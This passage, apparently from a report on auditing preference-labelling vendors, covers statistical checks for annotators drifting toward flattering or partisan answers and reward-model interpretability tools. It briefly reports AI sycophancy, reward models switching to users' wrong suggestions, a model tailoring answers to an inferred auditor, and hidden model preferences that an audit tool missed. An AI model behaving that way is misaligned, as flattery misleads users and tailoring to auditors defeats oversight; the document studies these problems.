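In the earlier worked example, majority voting chose the flattering answer in 59.4% of all pairs. To detect a shift to that share from a random sample, the client needs final labels on about 440 pairs from each group. To rule out a two-point shift, the client would have to relabel almost all of the project's 10,000 pairs.

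Looking only at unclear pairs requires far fewer labels, because the clear pairs mostly dilute the effect. On the unclear pairs, each annotator's chance of choosing the flattering answer rose from 50% to 90%, a change the client can detect with about 20 individual labels per group.

These figures assume that the labels are independent. Suppose the two groups label different pairs, each pair gets ten labels, and labels on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2. The client then needs 2.8 times as many labels (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1,230 instead of 440. Giving both groups the same pairs avoids much of this problem, because a flattering answer that is unusually appealing will then influence both groups' labels.

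### Comparing agreement within and between groups

The client can also measure whether people agree less with the other group than with their own. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) propose a measure for this, cross-kappa, in *Cross-replication Reliability*. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that every comparison is between one person from each group. It doesn't assume that either group is right.

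One study calculated kappa within cities and cross-kappa between them for four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For sadness, kappa was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest, and cross-kappa between the two was 0.47. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but cross-kappa was −0.03. People within each city tended to agree on which expressions showed contentment, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance.

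A low cross-kappa can also mean both groups are noisy. For awe, cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.08, but kappa within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' kappas. A result of 1 means the groups match as well as their internal noise allows. On this normalised measure, awe scored 0.69 for Mexico City and Budapest, and contentment scored −0.06 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur.

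The table shows these measures for the earlier project, in which 20% of pairs were unclear and the vendor's annotators chose the flattering answer for 90% of those pairs.

| Second group's flattering choices on unclear pairs | Kappa within vendor's group | Kappa within second group | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
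| 10% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

If the second group is the client's staff and they mostly want blunt answers, the result is the bottom row. Both groups look equally reliable on their own, and only comparing them reveals the problem. The middle row is easy to misread because the vendor's annotators just look more careful than the second group. The client should therefore repeat the calculation on unclear pairs alone. In the bottom row, people in the same group agree on 82% of those pairs, and people in different groups agree on only 18%.

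Cross-kappa doesn't show how the two groups differ. It would be just as low if the vendor's annotators were too blunt and the staff wanted warmth, so the client still has to count which answers each group prefers. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for comparing groups of annotators, also compares each group's most popular answer to each item, which is useful when the client trains on majority labels.

Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted annotators relabel a random subset, with at least two labels per item. They suggest checking for collusion or for guidelines that have become too simple if the ordinary annotators agree with one another much more than the trusted ones do. A vendor's calibration sessions could produce the same pattern. A client can also make this comparison between sessions, since each session's lead may have taught a different ruling.

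### Mirrored items

Mirrored items test whether annotators apply the same standard to both sides. The client writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in the user's stated opinion, keeps the two answers the same, and shows each version to a different random half of the annotators.

*SWAY* (2026) uses this design to measure sycophancy in language models, and the same arithmetic works for annotators. Suppose 90% of annotators choose the encouraging answer when the founder is sure the plan will work, but only 45% do when the founder doubts it. The founder's confidence has doubled the rate. The *SWAY* score is essentially the logarithm of that ratio, here about 0.30 in base 10. A score of 0 means the founder's opinion made no difference, and a score of 1 means it made the encouraging answer ten times as likely.

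Some difference may be legitimate, because a nervous founder might need a different tone. The test is more convincing when one answer contains a factual mistake that the user either shares or rejects, because annotators have little justification for preferring the mistake when the user believes it.

For political labels, the client can test for a shared shift by swapping the parties. One group of annotators might compare a one-sided answer with a balanced one about a Democratic bill, while another compares matching answers about a Republican bill. If annotators penalise the one-sided answer only when it favours Democrats, they have probably learned a partisan rule. Real issues are seldom symmetrical, and the evidence may support one bill better than the other, so people from both parties should check the items before annotators see them.

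Mirrored items can reveal a double standard even if the client's own reading is biased. They don't reveal shifts that affect both versions equally, such as a ruling that makes annotators prefer the warmer answer for every user. They also take time to write, and annotators who recognise them may answer more carefully than usual.

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics to test finished models for political bias. A client could run a similar test after training, but a bad result would not show that the vendor's labels caused it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises another problem, that a model may adapt its answers to whoever it assumes is asking. If it assumes that most people who ask political test questions are Democrats, flattery could look like a left-wing lean.

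### Labels from before and after a session

Vendors can keep each annotator's private labels from before and after a calibration session at almost no cost. On the business-plan pair, the number choosing encouragement rose from 18 to 37, so at least 19 annotators switched to it. This is unsurprising because the lead had just told them which answer to choose.

Pairs that annotators did not discuss in the session are more informative. Some should fall under the ruling and others should not, such as the one with the user who is sure that a herbal remedy will cure an infection. If annotators also shift toward the more encouraging response about the remedy, they have learned a broader rule than the lead intended.

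Labels might also change because annotators have had more practice. To check this, the vendor can send twenty of the forty annotators to the session and have the other twenty attend a week later. All forty label the same pairs during that week. Twenty people per group is roughly enough to detect a change from 50% to 90% in the share who choose a given response in a single pair, and detecting smaller changes requires more pairs.

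This test misses whatever annotators learned during onboarding, before they gave their first labels. The second labels also need to be hidden from the lead, because annotators who know the lead can see them may give the labels the lead wants.

### Jumps between guideline versions

If the vendor records the guideline version for each label, as Mercor advises, the client can compare how often annotators choose the flattering answer across versions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for jumps when a rubric changes. In the example, the rate would rise at version 1.1 from 50% to 90% on unclear pairs, but only from 50% to 58% across all pairs.

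A jump can also have an innocent cause, such as a batch of answers from a newer model that flatters users more often. To rule this out, the client can hide the same set of pairs in the work for every version. Annotators shouldn't know which pairs these are, since the observers in Taplin and Reid's experiment did better in the sessions they knew somebody would check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, similarly recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch changes in annotators' labels over time.

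The client also needs to allow for false alarms. If it checks twenty version changes at 5% significance, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant jump even if interpretation never shifted. Dividing the threshold by the number of checks, to 0.25% here, lowers that chance to about 5% but makes real shifts harder to detect.

Slow drift produces no sudden jump in the labels, and neither does a ruling that spreads by chat over several weeks. Plotting labels by date as well as by version may catch some of these changes, but the client has to ask for the necessary records in advance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available for analysis do not reliably identify annotators and often lack detailed logs of who received which task.

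### Reviewing the clarification log

Reviewing the log of rulings is probably the easiest test. Two people can mark whether each ruling favours the flattering answer, the blunt one or neither, without knowing which lead made it. They can also mark whether it favours one political side. Most rulings about spelling and bullet points won't favour any of these, so the reviewers can set them aside.

With 20 rulings left, at least 15 must lean the same way for the imbalance to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This test is fairly weak, because a lead who chose flattery three times out of four would reach that threshold only about 62% of the time. The count also gives equal weight to a ruling that affects five pairs and one that affects a thousand, so the reviewers should estimate how many pairs each ruling covers.

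A log whose rulings mostly lean one way may simply reflect what the client wanted, so the client's staff should decide the same cases themselves before reading the rulings. This review also misses any ruling that nobody wrote down. Private interviews can help find these, by asking a few annotators how they would label a contested pair and where they learned to do so. If several describe a rule that isn't in the log, the log is incomplete.

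### Inspecting what the reward model rewards

After training a reward model, the client can also check which answers score highly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested public reward models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer. When a model had originally preferred the correct answer, a wrong suggestion made it switch in 12–87% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

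The underlying language model may be responsible for a high rate. To isolate the effect of the labels, the client can train two reward models from the same language model, one on the vendor's labels and one on a reference group's labels for the same pairs. Apart from random variation in training, any consistent difference between the two reward models comes from the labels. But the client has to buy thousands of reference labels.

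Other tools show which traits annotators favor without a reward model. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI annotator to mark which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness. It then calculates how strongly the trait predicts people's choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one dataset of 10,000 pairs, longer answers scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. Across all traits, two sets from the same kind of annotator differed by at most 0.02, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably real. A client could compare a vendor's labels with a reference group's in the same way.

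This works best if the client already knows which trait to look for, but the client may never have thought of "respects the user's confidence". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a more open-ended method, which derives readable principles from the preference data. The tool in *Feedback Forensics* can use this method to propose traits to test.

Work from 2025 used sparse autoencoders for the same purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns the long lists of numbers inside a language model into features that people can often name, with only a few active at a time. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied one to the differences between the answers in each pair. For each dataset, the autoencoder learned 32 features, and about four were active in a typical pair. An AI model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated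 how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

In the Community Alignment dataset, optimistic answers that left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often. The lead's ruling on business plans would produce a similar preference, though there is no sign that any ruling caused this one. Movva and colleagues also found that 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so much of what annotators prefer remains unexplained.

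The method finds correlations, which can mislead. In the same dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, apparently because sustainability had nothing to do with the users' questions. The method also analyses answers without their prompts and probably cannot detect whether an answer is correct, so it might not distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. A client that suspects the business-plan ruling should analyse prompts from confident users separately.

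Once the client has found an unwanted preference, it may not need to buy new labels. On Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusing requests, even harmful ones. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

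In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the internal activations of a trained reward model. They ranked 16,384 features by how much each one's activity differed between preferred and rejected answers. The top feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. They used small models and focused on safety, so it is unclear how well the method would detect flattery or a political tilt. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, which lets developers trace each score to a few features.

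General-purpose audits of the finished chatbot are less likely to help. Petri is a tool in which one AI model questions another to find bad behaviour. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers hid arbitrary preferences in models and found that Petri's standard settings under-reported them, because those settings target misconduct. They had to rewrite the auditor's instructions and the scoring to look for unusual but consistent preferences. An auditor checking for lies and sabotage might likewise miss excessive warmth towards founders.

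### Preventing a shift

Preventing a shift is usually easier than correcting thousands of labels. The client's main safeguard is to make or approve the important rulings itself. It could require its approval for any ruling that affects more than 1% of pairs, or that concerns politics, morality or how to treat a user who is wrong. The vendor can settle questions about spelling and formatting and report its decisions afterwards.

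The client should also write the graded examples for contested topics. Its staff can attend calibration sessions, but they should hear the annotators' reasons before giving an opinion. Otherwise annotators may treat a casual remark from the client as a ruling.

Vendors should keep dissenting labels rather than overwrite them with the agreed answer. A reward model fitted to the business-plan labels from before the session would score the list only about 0.2 points higher (ln(22 ÷ 18)), while one fitted to the labels from after the session would score the encouraging answer about 2.5 points higher (ln(37 ÷ 3)). A client needs both sets of labels to see that annotators were almost evenly split before the session and to choose which set to use.

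Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work that uses annotators' disagreement to train models. One method, jury learning, keeps dissenting annotators' perspectives instead of reducing them to a majority label. Another study found that models that preserved individual perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. A majority label can hide a minority's preference. Movva and colleagues report that Community Alignment's annotators mostly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer could use this difference to adapt a chatbot's formatting to each user without adapting its politics.

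A client can keep dissenting labels without training on them. If the client has a clear intended reading, labels that contradict it will only add noise to the training data, so the client should keep them just for audits. Annotators could follow the ruling but tick a box if they would have chosen the other answer. Ticking it must not affect their scores, or few will do it.

### Cost, delay and the client's own bias

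A vendor could object that all these checks make labelling slow and expensive. With three labels per pair, the 10,000-pair project needs 30,000 labels. Having a second group relabel 440 pairs three times adds 1,320 labels, or 4.4%, plus the cost of training the group. Testing for a two-point shift the same way would nearly double the number of labels. Few clients could justify that, so most should start with the log, the 200 contested pairs and the labels from before and after each session. A second group makes sense if those first checks find a problem or if the project covers sensitive subjects.

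Waiting for the client's approval can also hold up annotators who are paid by the task. The vendor can reduce the delay by setting aside the affected pairs and giving people other work. If the client hasn't replied within, say, two days, the lead could make a provisional ruling and mark the labels that depend on it. The client could reverse the ruling later without searching the whole dataset.

The most serious objection is that the client may be the biased party. Most of these tests measure how far the labels are from the client's reading, so a vendor that delivers a partisan client's preferences will pass. xAI's tutors, for example, could have matched the company's ratings perfectly. A client's staff may also be more alike than the annotators, and the vendor's reading is sometimes better. Before correcting a shift, the client should ask the lead to explain the ruling. For political subjects,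 the client should include people from different parties in the reference group and examine each party's labels separately, since an average could hide disagreement between the parties.

### What clients require of vendors

Contracts between AI developers and annotation vendors are mostly confidential, so outsiders know little about the checks they require. Published standards and tests give only indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* reports that its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for AI governance. That certification alone does not show whether anyone compares vendors' rulings with Anthropic's intentions. The political bias tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 examine chatbots' answers rather than the labels the companies buy. The US federal purchasing rules described earlier do not list annotators' guidelines among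 the documents that agencies must request.

One leak suggests that a client can be unaware of important guidance. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) summarises a July 2025 Business Insider report on a spreadsheet that listed which websites Surge AI's workers should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's AI. The approved sources included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the banned ones included the *New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it.

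The list may have had a legal purpose, such as avoiding copyright disputes, and it is not evidence of a political tilt. But if Anthropic's account is right, a vendor gave its workers detailed instructions about sources without the client's knowledge. A contract could require the vendor to hand over every document it gives annotators, the clarification log, and the labels from before each calibration session.
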